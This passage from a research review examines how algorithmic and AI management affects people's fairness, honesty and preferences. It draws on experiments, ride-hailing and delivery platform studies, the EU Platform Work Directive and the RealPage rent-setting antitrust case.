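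### Treatment of other people after an unfair AI

The way an AI treats people can spill over into how they treat others, even if the AI isn't designed to persuade them of anything. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments with 2,425 people. Either an AI or a human first gave each person an unfair share of money or tasks. The person then played another game, in which they could give up something of their own to punish a human who had acted selfishly. In three of the experiments, punishing also rewarded a player who had been fair.

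| Experiment | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (499 people) | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a (401 people, a year before ChatGPT's release) | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b (521 people, a year after it) | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 (1,004 people, with real payments in the second game) | 64.0% | 77.4% |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the gap arose because people blamed the AI less for treating them unfairly and so had less desire to punish injustice afterwards. A worker who accepts an unfair rota because an algorithm wrote it might then be slower to object when a supervisor cheats a colleague.

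Unlike the machine penalty, this effect concerns how people treat other people, which makes it the most direct evidence that dealing with an AI can corrupt them morally. It appeared in all four experiments and held for money as well as for unfair tasks. But the reported comparisons are all between an unfair AI and an unfair human, so they can't show whether the AI lowered punishment or the human raised it. Suppose 80% of people would have punished the wrongdoer if nobody had wronged them first. Then in experiment 2b the AI reduced punishment by about 6 percentage points and the human raised it by about 4. If 74% would have punished anyway, the AI made no difference, and the whole gap came from people angered by a human. The word "indifference" fits only if the AI lowered punishment below its usual level.

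Participants made the punishment decision in the next game, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasted until the following day. An operator might welcome workers who object less to unfairness, but the AI in these experiments was not given that goal, and the results are not evidence of drift.

### A lasting change toward fairness

People sometimes become more willing to punish unfairness after dealing with an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people respond to offers in an ultimatum game. Those who believed their answers would train an AI refused unfair offers more often, apparently to teach it to be fair. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports five experiments, each with roughly 200–300 people and payouts of $1 to $6.

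People who had trained the AI continued to refuse unfair offers more often after they had stopped training it. This could be a preference shift, if practising fairness made them care about it more, or it could be a habit. Someone who has turned down many low offers may turn down the next one without thinking about why. Raising the stakes or changing the game might separate the two explanations, because a habit should weaken when the situation looks different, while a stronger wish for fairness should carry over.

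Both this experiment and the one on indifference measured whether people would pay to punish unfairness, but their results went in opposite directions. This may be because Zhang's participants had to accept what the AI gave them, whereas Treiman's thought they were teaching it. If so, workers who could correct an AI boss might end up with stronger standards than workers who could only put up with it, though nobody has tested this. The AI didn't move people toward its own objective in either experiment, and more refusals would hurt an operator that wanted to make low offers.

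Qian and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that AI agents that bargain hard could erode norms of fairness. This could happen if people who received low offers all day came to see them as normal and began making them to one another. But people might also learn to refuse them, as Treiman's participants did. To find out, researchers could have people bargain for several weeks with either a hard or a fair agent, and then divide money with strangers.

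### What a decisive experiment would need

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Choices and errors | During the task |
| Werner and colleagues; Sabour and colleagues | Imagined choices and ratings | After the conversation |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choice of book, then book or cash | Same session, about 11 minutes in all |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Views and donations | About 4.5 months for donations |
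| Velez and colleagues | Views | End of the eight weeks; three weeks for social media |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 14–16 days |
| Shi and colleagues | Stated preference for AI or human | End of the 28 days |
| Zhang and colleagues | Costly punishment | The next game |
| Treiman and colleagues | Refusals, possibly from habit | After the training had ended |

Most of the experiments with follow-ups studied conversation, but an AI boss influences people largely through pay and assignments. The experiment that used rewards to steer people had no follow-up. For a decisive test, researchers would have an AI system steer people through their work, then remove the system and observe what they chose.

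A delivery firm could let researchers randomly divide its couriers into four groups. An AI would schedule two groups, trying to get one to prefer morning shifts and the other evening shifts. Human dispatchers would schedule the other two, with the same targets and the same control over offers. These targets are harmless, so the study would be easier to justify than one that tries to lower couriers' pay demands. Opposite targets would also show whether the objective matters, because if contact with an AI simply made people like mornings, both AI groups would shift towards mornings.

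After three months, the couriers stop using the system. Some weeks later, a different firm with a human manager offers them both morning and evening shifts and tells them truthfully what each pays and how busy it will be. Each courier says how much extra pay they would need to take the shift they like less, and the firm acts on the answer. If the AI's morning group still wants mornings more than its evening group does, mistaken beliefs and current incentives can't easily explain the difference. The break gives old routines time to fade, though another test after several months would help to distinguish preference from habit. The researchers would also have to test the couriers who quit, because the difference could otherwise come from which couriers stayed.

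If the two human-managed groups ended up as far apart as the two AI-managed groups, the study would have found a preference shift that any persistent boss can cause. To test for moral corruption, the researchers would need separate measures, such as whether couriers report die rolls honestly to a human and whether they help a stranger when given the chance. They would take these measures before the three months and again after the break, and compare all the couriers under the AI with all those under humans.

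Measuring real choices matters because persuasion can affect attitudes and behaviour differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore measured both, and found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

The study would have to be large. By a standard calculation for comparing two groups, a study needs about 120 people per group to detect a difference of 0.36 standard deviations four times out of five. A difference of 0.1, about what remained of the social media effect after three weeks, requires about 1,600 per group, and a difference of 0.034 requires about 13,600. Measuring everyone beforehand reduces these numbers considerably, which is partly how Velez and colleagues could detect such a small effect.

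Research ethics also limits how such a study can be run. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) had agents with hidden incentives talk to people, and revealed the incentive at the end of the session. This protects participants, but it may also undo the influence before researchers can test whether it lasts. A long study would need the couriers' consent to a delayed explanation, and telling them too much about why the explanation is delayed might put them on their guard.

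## Platform work: company records, interviews and surveys

The best evidence on long exposure to an AI boss comes from people whom software already manages, at least until a delivery firm agrees to an experiment like the one with four groups of couriers. Platform workers spend months or years under an app, and a low score can reduce their income. But nobody assigned them to the app at random, and few of the records include a human manager for comparison.

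### How common algorithmic management is

The broadest figures come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which summarises a 2025 study based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. The managers said whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

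These figures overstate how many firms have anything like an AI boss. They include software that draws up a rota or collects data about workers without processing it, and many of the tools use no AI. Evaluation tools, which set targets, rank workers, or reward and punish them, come closer to having a boss's power. About 35% of managers in the four European countries said that their firms had one, compared with 11% in Japan and 90% in the United States. In every country, tools that punish poor work were less common than tools that reward good work.

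A survey of managers also can't show how many workers each tool affects, since a firm counts the same whether its software schedules one team or the whole workforce. Surveying workers would help, but one survey described in UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* had only about 1,400 respondents across Europe. The union federation headlined its finding that one worker in three is "left in the dark", but people who answer a union's questionnaire may not be typical.

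Platform workers, who get their jobs through an app, are the clearest case. About 43 million people in the European Union work this way, for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

### Detours by taxi and Uber drivers

A driver who takes a needlessly long route to the airport cheats the passenger, who usually can't tell. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2021) found that New York's taxi drivers did this more than its Uber drivers.

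In the 2019 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues matched 90,431 pairs of taxi and Uber trips from the first half of 2016. The trips in each pair began on the same street, in the same direction and within 15 minutes of each other, and ended in the same place. On short trips within Manhattan, where a detour earns little and delays the next fare, taxi and Uber drivers covered almost the same distance. Relative to that benchmark, taxi drivers took routes about 8% longer on airport trips with a metered fare. On a ten-mile trip, that adds about $2 to the fare.

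The gap was about 9% when the passenger seemed to come from outside the city and 7% when the passenger was local. It almost vanished on trips between Manhattan and Kennedy airport, for which taxis charged a flat $52, so a detour earned the driver nothing.

Uber drivers risked more than taxi drivers did by taking a detour. Their passengers could follow the route on a phone, and rated almost three-quarters of trips. Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often because the route was inefficient, while passengers complained about one taxi trip in 6,356.

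Better navigation does not seem to explain Uber's shorter routes, because it should have shortened Uber's trips to Kennedy as well. Taxi drivers probably weren't taking longer routes to save time either, since on a popular route to LaGuardia airport, those who took the longest way arrived about 5% later than those who took the middle one. To check whether honest drivers preferred Uber, Liu and colleagues looked at 1,999 people who drove taxis in 2013 and had switched to Uber by 2016. As taxi drivers, they had taken longer airport routes than Uber drivers did. By 2016, the remaining taxi drivers were taking metered airport routes about 5% longer than those taken by the drivers who had switched.

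Many of the same people therefore appear to have stopped cheating when they moved to the app. The researchers could not follow the drivers who stayed with taxis, so they cannot rule out that all taxi drivers became more honest over those years. One of the three authors also worked for Uber, which supplied its trip data.

But the drivers' values need not have changed. When demand is high, Uber applies surge pricing, which multiplies fares and makes each extra mile worth more. During surges, the gap in route length between taxi and Uber drivers on metered airport trips shrank from about 8% to about 7%, because Uber drivers took slightly longer routes. The paper's 2019 version described this as a minor effect, but the 2021 version interprets it as a sign that Uber's safeguards do not fully prevent detours. Drivers who detour more when it pays more seem to be weighing the gain against the risk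 of a complaint.

This is evidence against the idea that working for an app makes people less honest in general. But it compares drivers an app watched closely with drivers hardly anyone watched. A human dispatcher who saw every route and heard from most passengers might have prevented just as many detours.

The same monitoring also discouraged some useful initiative. When an Uber trip was already shorter than the matching taxi trip, shortening it further made a high rating less likely, perhaps because passengers distrust any departure from the route on the screen. One driver told Liu and colleagues that Uber's map sometimes includes a U-turn to reach the exact address when the passenger could cross the street instead. Drivers who make the U-turn anyway are adjusting to what earns a good rating, although the wasted time benefits neither Uber nor the passenger.

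### Red lights and delivery deadlines

Delivery riders can save time by breaking traffic rules, which benefits the platform but endangers pedestrians. If an AI boss leads riders to do this, it causes both moral corruption and drift toward the operator.

The best-known case is that of delivery riders in China. According to Sixth Tone, an investigation by *Renwu* magazine found that the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2017, and that many riders broke traffic rules to avoid penalties for lateness. China Daily reports that the time limits tightened as riders delivered faster, because the system learned from their times. Riders who ran red lights to meet one limit could therefore have helped shorten the next one. The theory of induced shifts describes this kind of feedback between a system and its own data.

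Under these limits, riders also have to make up for other people's delays. *Reducing traffic violations in the online food delivery industry*, a study in Xi'an, found that platforms and merchants typically allowed 30–40 minutes, including the wait for the food, which often left riders less than 30 minutes for the trip to the customer. Riders interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) said they could report a slow restaurant twice and get six more minutes each time. But the extra minutes applied only to that restaurant's order, so a rider carrying three meals who waited 12 minutes for one could still be late with the other two.

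*From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, an analysis of what riders write, found that they often describe running red lights as a practical response to the algorithm. Many say they would stop if they had enough time. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because people tend to find excuses for breaking rules. They are more believable in light of *Delivery workers’ subordinate work in delivery platform companies and street accidents*, which found that 88% of the workers it studied wore helmets, although running red lights was a problem among them. Wearing a helmet takes almost no time compared with waiting at a red light, which may take a minute. Riders who had stopped caring about safety would presumably neglect helmets too.

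We can't work out the size of the effect from this evidence, because riders' explanations don't show how many violations result from cutting five minutes off a time limit. Delivery riders may not even break more rules than other people on the road. Researchers in Australia found that food delivery cyclists were no more likely than private cyclists to run a red light or ride without a helmet.

After the *Renwu* report, the delivery company Meituan promised riders an eight-minute buffer on delivery deadlines. If it introduced the buffer in some cities before others, its records could show whether the deadlines cause riders' traffic violations. If they do, violations should fall first in the cities with the buffer. They should stay the same if riders would hurry anyway to fit in more orders.

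### Deadlines that riders only imagine

Some delivery workers hurry to avoid penalties that do not exist. *Work health and safety of food delivery workers in the gig economy* (Convery and colleagues, 2021) reports that Australian workers commonly took the app's delivery times as deadlines. They believed that lateness would lower their ratings, lose them good shifts and eventually end their work on the platform. The platforms meant the times only as estimates, and lateness had none of these effects. Only 5% of the workers surveyed said they never rushed.

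In this case, the operator may get faster deliveries because workers hold a false belief that it has done little to correct. The workers want the same things as before, and they respond sensibly to a rule they have imagined. A human manager could leave staff with the same false impression, but the staff could ask the manager what happens if they are late.

The researchers then tried to correct the belief in a randomised trial with 14,281 workers in Sydney and Melbourne, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, which helped to design it. Some workers received messages in the app explaining that the delivery times were estimates. The Centre for Work Health and Safety's *Road safety messaging trial summary report* records that only a minority opened the messages, and that the messages did not change what workers believed about penalties. The trial therefore could not show whether workers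 would slow down if they knew the truth. It does suggest that a notice in an app may do little to change a belief that workers have formed by guessing how the app works.

### Uber drivers before and after dynamic pricing

An operator can also change the terms of work and leave drivers to adapt. Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In 2023, it introduced dynamic pricing, under which an algorithm sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

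*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied the change using records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. The drivers obtained the records by using their legal right to see the data Uber held about them. The table compares the years before and after the change. Its figures are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel.

| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
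|---|---|---|---|
| Counting time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Counting only trips and driving to the pickup | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

On these averages, drivers spent about 60% of their working time on paid activity before the change and 53% after it, and the extra waiting accounts for roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Uber took its largest shares from the most expensive fares.

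Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, so the fall wasn't only due to new drivers bringing down the average. But dynamic pricing may not have been the cause. Drivers complained that Uber had recruited heavily, and more drivers competing for the same passengers would mean more waiting under any pricing rule. Binns and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. Their sample also came from people who had signed up with Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers, and these people may have had more trouble with Uber than most.

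Even if dynamic pricing did lower pay, drivers who keep working for less may differ from the driver in the example of the two trips, whose minimum fell from 10 to 7. One told the researchers, "we do not have any other option". Drivers were reluctant to refuse poorly paid trips because they feared someone else would take them. They also expected newcomers to accept trips that experienced drivers would refuse. In that case, the average driver would become less demanding even if no individual driver did.

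The drivers also took lower pay less calmly than some of the workers in the Minecraft factory, and some said Uber was robbing them. The drivers had years of earlier earnings to compare with their current pay, and they talked to one another.

The trade union federation TUC argues that dynamic pay works by constantly testing what rates workers will accept. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was starting to target trips according to drivers' preferences and behaviour, "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This confirms that Uber wants to fit offers to individuals, but not that the offers change what drivers want. The pay records can't show that either, because they contain only what drivers accepted from Uber.

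### Rewards for working the hours the system favours

Company records also show how an app can move people toward its objective without giving orders. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, analysed transactions at a large ride-hailing company in Asia. Drivers could choose their hours, but the assignment algorithm favoured those who worked long days, or consecutive hours around midday or late at night. The favoured drivers earned 8% more per hour.

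A driver who notices that the algorithm rewards long days has a reason to work longer, and the operator gets a more reliable supply of drivers. But the driver's motive is money, so they might go back to shorter days if the reward disappeared. Some drivers may have worked long days before the algorithm rewarded them. A human dispatcher could also favour drivers who work long days.

Bonuses can have a stronger effect because they make a single trip very valuable. In *The House Always Wins*, Dubal describes Domingo, a driver who was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus from Uber. The bonus averages about $1 a trip, but Domingo would get none of it if he stopped at 95, so he had a strong reason to accept almost any fare for the last trip. The bonuses changed every week, and some weeks his friends were offered one and he wasn't. Sales managers have long set targets of this kind,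 but few could set a different one for each of several thousand people every week.

### The same app produces compliance and resistance

Binns and colleagues also discussed the data with 15 drivers. One said that when no offers come after turning down two trips, the driver wonders whether the system is ignoring them and concludes, "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". The drivers had inferred from a pause in offers that Uber punished refusals, and they obeyed this rule although Uber had never told them it existed.

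Drivers may be partly right to suspect that the system penalizes them for refusing trips. Those whose hourly pay held up after dynamic pricing began tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. But drivers who refuse trips also spend more time waiting for the next one, which would lower their hourly pay even if the system did not respond to refusals.

Drivers in the same group also resisted. When Uber stopped showing them what passengers paid, some began asking the passengers. One driver who earned £32 for a trip learned that the passenger had paid £64. Drivers found the question awkward, and Uber later banned it.

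Both reactions protect a driver's income, so they are less contradictory than they seem. Uber records every refusal, so drivers comply there, but it can't easily hear their conversations with passengers. This matches the coercion argument's prediction that people obey a machine mainly where it can detect disobedience. It also counts against a preference shift, because drivers who had adopted Uber's aims would have no need to investigate its share of the fare.

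Food delivery riders have found more ways around the software. *Perceived algorithmic control and anti-algorithm behaviors* reports riders' answers to questions about four: marking an order as delivered early with the customer's consent, faking their location to get orders, switching on the app only in busy areas, and refusing orders from badly rated merchants. The first two are lies, and the second may take work from riders who are actually nearby. The other two are ordinary choices about when and for whom to work, so a rider can score high on "anti-algorithm behaviour" without being dishonest.

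Riders who mark orders as delivered before they are, to escape a tight deadline, may also be tightening the deadline for every rider without seeing it. This could happen if the platform sets its time limits partly from recorded delivery times, as in the Chinese reports, because each false record makes deliveries look faster than they were.

In *Algorithmic control and gig workers' facades of conformity*, Guo (2024) studied workers on a Chinese food delivery platform who pretend to go along with what is expected of them. An operator that looked only at their conduct could mistake this for loyalty. The difference would show when the monitoring stopped, because workers who were pretending would have no reason to continue.

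Ratings also give customers some of the boss's power. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* explains that platforms feed ratings into the algorithms that decide how visible workers are, which incentives they can get and whether they keep their jobs. Customers have little accountability for how they use this power, and the paper cites scholars who suggest that verbal attacks, sexual harassment and the withholding of pay are more common on platforms than in other service work. If so, an AI boss may corrupt customers more than workers. But platforms also bring strangers together in private cars and at front doors, which may make abuse easier whether the boss is an AI or a person.

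### What surveys say about misconduct

Many researchers have asked platform workers directly about control and misconduct. In *Does algorithmic control facilitate platform workers' deviant behavior toward customers?*, Wang, Wang and Li (2024) surveyed 377 ride-hailing drivers in China in three phases. Drivers who reported more algorithmic control also reported more misconduct toward customers. The researchers argue that constant control uses up drivers' self-control, leaving them with less when a passenger is annoying.

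The survey also suggests two factors that might reduce the problem. Control went with less exhaustion when drivers found the algorithm more transparent, and exhausted drivers misbehaved less if they depended on the platform for their income. The second result suggests that dependent drivers restrain themselves to avoid being penalized for a complaint, not because they have better character.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Gig worker's perceived algorithmic management, stress appraisal, and destructive deviant behavior*, surveyed 423 food delivery riders. Algorithmic management was associated with more misconduct when riders experienced it as an obstacle, and with less when they experienced it as a challenge. The misconduct included bad behaviour toward the family as well as at work. Of the surveys, this one comes closest to showing a spillover onto other people, but riders with troubles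 at home might also be more likely to see the app as an obstacle.

The surveys share a weakness, which is that the same person reports both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Someone who resents the job may describe the app as more controlling and also admit to more rudeness, even if the app doesn't cause the rudeness. Asking the questions weeks apart, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces the influence of a bad day but not of a lasting grievance. Drivers may also hide misconduct, and those who trust the researchers least may hide the most.

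Drivers on one platform work under much the same software, so when one perceives more control than another, the difference may come from the drivers themselves. Misconduct could also cause the perception of control, because a driver who has insulted passengers may receive warnings and then feel closely watched.

Misconduct may also have causes other than algorithmic control. *Platform riders' occupational stigma consciousness and workplace deviant behavior* (2022) surveyed 354 riders and traced misconduct to their sense that other people look down on the job. If security guards send a rider to the back entrance, the rider may be rude to customers as a result, and having a human dispatcher wouldn't change that. None of these surveys includes a comparison group of workers with human managers.

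Platform records could avoid several of these problems. A company could introduce a new form of monitoring for randomly chosen drivers and count complaints from passengers, who wouldn't know which drivers were chosen. Complaints miss some misconduct, but they don't depend on what drivers are willing to admit.

### Software or piece rates

Much of this behaviour is older than the software. Taxi drivers took long routes because the meter paid them by the mile. *Study on Instant Delivery Service Riders' Safety and Health* notes that paying riders by the job encourages them to work fast, skip breaks and run red lights. It also reports that many restaurants in Korea promise quick delivery, which often puts riders in danger. A restaurant owner who took orders by telephone and promised delivery within 30 minutes could put riders under the same pressure as an app.

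The rider's calculation is the same in both cases. If running a light saves a rider a lateness penalty of 3, and the police catch one rider in fifty and impose a fine of 50, the fine costs 1 on average and the rider gains 2, leaving aside the danger. A rider could reach this conclusion without an AI boss or a change of values. *Fining drivers hasn't worked*, an article in the UCLA Anderson Review, makes a similar point about why fines fail to deter riders. The paper it describes, *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries*, uses a model to show that society gains most when the government penalises only the platform, as long as the penalty is not too high. A platform that has to pay for its riders' violations has a reason to allow them more time.

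Software seems to add something to piece rates. It can shorten a time limit whenever riders get faster, vary pay from trip to trip, and give different drivers different bonuses. It can also hide the rules, which leads workers to try to avoid penalties they have only guessed at. Human managers can do these things too, but only on a much smaller scale.

Nobody has measured how much these additions matter. A fair test would compare couriers managed by an app with couriers managed by a human dispatcher, with the same piece rate, deadlines and penalties for both groups. If both groups ran red lights equally often, the pay scheme would be to blame. If the app's couriers ran more, researchers could publish the rules or freeze the time limits to see which feature was responsible.

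### What the Platform Work Directive could reveal

In October 2024 the European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive, which should make such research easier because it obliges platforms to explain their systems. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls people's work, the directive presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). Its rules on algorithmic management give workers rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

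Each EU member state had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 did so, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About half of the other countries were debating bills. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the process to weaken existing labour law.

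The directive's rights to information and review are meant for workers, so even where it is in force, researchers will probably depend on workers to share what they learn. Binns and colleagues showed that this is possible under existing data protection law but takes a lot of work. Platforms often answered requests only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers, and for one year Uber's files no longer included what passengers had paid.

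Trip records don't show what drivers know about the platform's rules. If a platform told drivers that refusing trips did not affect future offers, researchers could see whether they began to refuse more. If they did, they had been accepting trips because of a false belief. Disclosure might also affect honesty. In Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment, far fewer students told the biggest possible lie to a machine when they knew how it checked them, and Wang and colleagues' survey also links transparency with less misconduct.

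Because of the delay, couriers in Italy may learn how their app works a year or more before couriers elsewhere, often while working for the same company. Researchers could then compare how conduct changes in each place. But the same laws may also turn many couriers into employees, with different pay and hours, so a fall in red-light running might come from an hourly wage rather than from disclosure.

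Disclosure alone won't reveal a preference shift, however. Researchers would still have to follow drivers after they leave the app.

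## Cases: rent-setting software and shops run by language models

Platforms rarely explain how they get workers to follow their software, but a lawsuit can reveal some of this. When the US government sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, it quoted the company's internal guidance and training sessions in its complaint. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives language models real businesses to run, has let them hire and direct staff in a shop and a café.

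One case can refute a claim about every AI boss or show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. It also rarely shows that the AI was the cause, because nobody ran the same building or shop with a human in the same role.

### How RealPage's software recommended rents

Every morning, RealPage's products YieldStar and AI Revenue Management gave property managers a recommended rent for each floor plan, or type of apartment. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. In AI Revenue Management, the newer product, one model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply, and two others predicted how likely current tenants were to renew. Rules called guardrails could override the result, and the government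 says these overrides tended to push rents above the competitive level.

The manager could accept a recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or choose another price. The government's amended complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), alleges that RealPage deliberately made it easiest to accept. The manager could accept all 12 recommendations at once, but had to reject them one at a time and write a business reason for each. The reason had to concern something the model couldn't take into account, such as renovations in the building, and not just a preference for a different price.

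A RealPage pricing advisor usually reviewed each rejection. If the advisor disagreed, the dispute went to the landlord's regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss.

RealPage also pressed landlords to use auto-accept, which by default automatically approved recommended rent changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. It trained its advisors to suggest that landlords who didn't want auto-accept switch it on with a limit of 0%. This had no immediate effect on rents, but from then on the advisor only had to persuade the landlord to raise the limit.

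Landlords who used the advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to change leasing agents' commissions to encourage sales that raised revenue. An agent who might have preferred to fill an empty apartment at a low rent could therefore lose money by doing so.

### How often managers followed the recommendations

According to the complaint, landlords set 40–50% of rents for new leases within 1% of RealPage's recommendation between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5%, and more than 85% were within 5%. The government uses the wider ranges to argue that RealPage influenced even managers who didn't fully accept its prices.

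The 85% figure probably overstates this influence. Suppose the software recommends raising a rent from $1,940 to $2,000 and the manager refuses. The final rent of $1,940 is still within 5% of the recommendation, so it counts toward the 85%. A manager who had never seen the recommendation might often set a rent in that range too.

The narrow measure can also err in the opposite direction, by understating the software's influence. If the manager compromises on $1,970, the rent is 1.5% below the recommendation and doesn't count as an acceptance, even though the software may have caused the increase. The complaint adds that the software adjusted the prices of individual apartments after the manager had decided on the price for the floor plan, and that the effects of acceptances could accumulate.

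An earlier suit by renters, Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), alleged that RealPage told landlords to accept its prices at least 80% of the time. By RealPage's own measure, landlords accepted them much less often. They could evidently resist the pressure, although the averages don't show how hard that was for a particular manager.

### Advisor, boss or counterparty

Of the six roles, the software mainly acted as an advisor to landlords, who chose to buy it. It became more of a delegate when they switched on auto-accept and let it set rents within limits they could widen or narrow.

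A property manager employed by the landlord had less choice. The software had some of a boss's power over this person, because it set a daily task and required an explanation for disobedience. But people had to enforce its recommendations. A regional manager could listen to a property manager's reasons and agree, whereas the app in the courier example penalised every refusal itself. RealPage's system is therefore better evidence that software can help human bosses control their staff than that people yield more readily to a machine.

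One of RealPage's clients valued the reviews because they stopped property managers from acting on emotions. Suppose a manager wants to spare a long-standing tenant a rent increase. RealPage wouldn't accept sympathy as a business reason, so the manager may have to argue with a superior or give in. Giving in would help the landlord and hurt the tenant. It would be both drift and moral corruption if the manager would have resisted a human pricing consultant who had the same backing from superiors.

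But the manager may give in and still want to help the tenant. The complaint contains no evidence about what managers wanted after they stopped using the software. Incentives and the effort of refusing are enough to explain why many of them followed the software.

Some landlords who used the software were already in the habit of cooperating with their rivals. The complaint describes regular phone calls between competitors, shared online documents, and a suggestion at an industry event that they hold cocktail hours to exchange information. A senior director at the property company Cushman & Wakefield admitted that collecting information from competitors had long been common. The software may have made cooperation easier and more precise.

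The software was a counterparty to tenants, but most of them presumably saw only a price and dealt with the landlord's staff. They couldn't treat the software worse for being a machine if they didn't know it was there. The case can therefore show what an AI counterparty costs people, but not whether it makes them less honest or less kind.

### The government's case and the settlements

The government sued in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. It alleged that RealPage and landlords had broken antitrust law by agreeing to share confidential information and by agreeing to use software that aligned their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, or trying to. According to the Justice Department, RealPage and landlords described how the software would affect their prices by saying that a rising tide lifts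 all ships.

RealPage and the government proposed a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms are:

- With limited exceptions, the software can't use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- RealPage can't impede landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and each landlord must set its own limits for auto-accept.
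- Any limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's antitrust deal with RealPage, Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing under the deal, according to Rico (2025). WSOC-TV reported after the approval that North Carolina was continuing its own case. A group of states also rejects RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

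Renters reached separate settlements with some of the companies they had sued. The settlements create a $359,925,000 fund for people who rented apartments covered by RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A federal court in Tennessee has approved them, Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and because they settled, the court did not decide who was right. The description of how RealPage pressed managers therefore remains an allegation, though quotations from the company's staff and documents support it.

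The federal settlement may also offer a way to study why managers obey the software. If they reject many more recommendations once rejecting them is easy, the paperwork and reviews probably explain much of their earlier compliance. If they don't, they may trust the software or follow it out of habit. But the settlement also changes the data behind the recommendations, so managers may reject more because the recommendations are worse, or fewer because the recommendations are more moderate. A landlord could separate these effects by no longer requiring written reasons for rejections in randomly chosen buildings, while using the same version of the software in all its buildings.

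### The effect on rents

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) tried to isolate the effect of landlords coordinating their prices through software. It estimated that coordination added an average of $70 a month to the rent of each apartment in buildings that used the algorithms, and cost renters more than $3.8 billion in 2023. These figures come from a summary by NLIHC, a housing advocacy group, titled *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

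*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of $25 a month per apartment for 2019, affecting about 4.2 million apartments. Dividing the White House total by $70 a month gives about 4.5 million apartments, so the two estimates differ mainly in the effect on each apartment.

When rents rise after landlords adopt rent-setting software, the reason can be innocent. If demand is growing, the software may just respond sooner than people do. Calder-Wang and Kim tested this explanation using the recession of 2008–2010. Software that only responds faster should cut rents in a downturn and fill more apartments. During the recession, buildings that had adopted the software did have lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings that hadn't. During the recovery of 2014–2016, buildings with the software had higher rents and more empty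 apartments than similar buildings without it.

To look for coordination, they then modelled how tenants choose among apartments. When one of two competing buildings raises its rent, some of its tenants move to the other. A landlord who cares only about the first building counts them as lost, but software that maximises the two buildings' joint profit counts the rent they pay at the other building, so it recommends a higher rent. Before RealPage bought its main rival in 2017, prices among users of the same software fitted a model of joint profit maximisation better than one in which each maximised profit separately. The same was not true between users of different software. After the purchase, the test was inconclusive.

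The $25 is the difference between those two ways of setting rents. It doesn't prove that anyone agreed to coordinate, and Calder-Wang and Kim say they did not detect such an agreement. In a related draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues examine whether pooled information could raise rents even without collusion.

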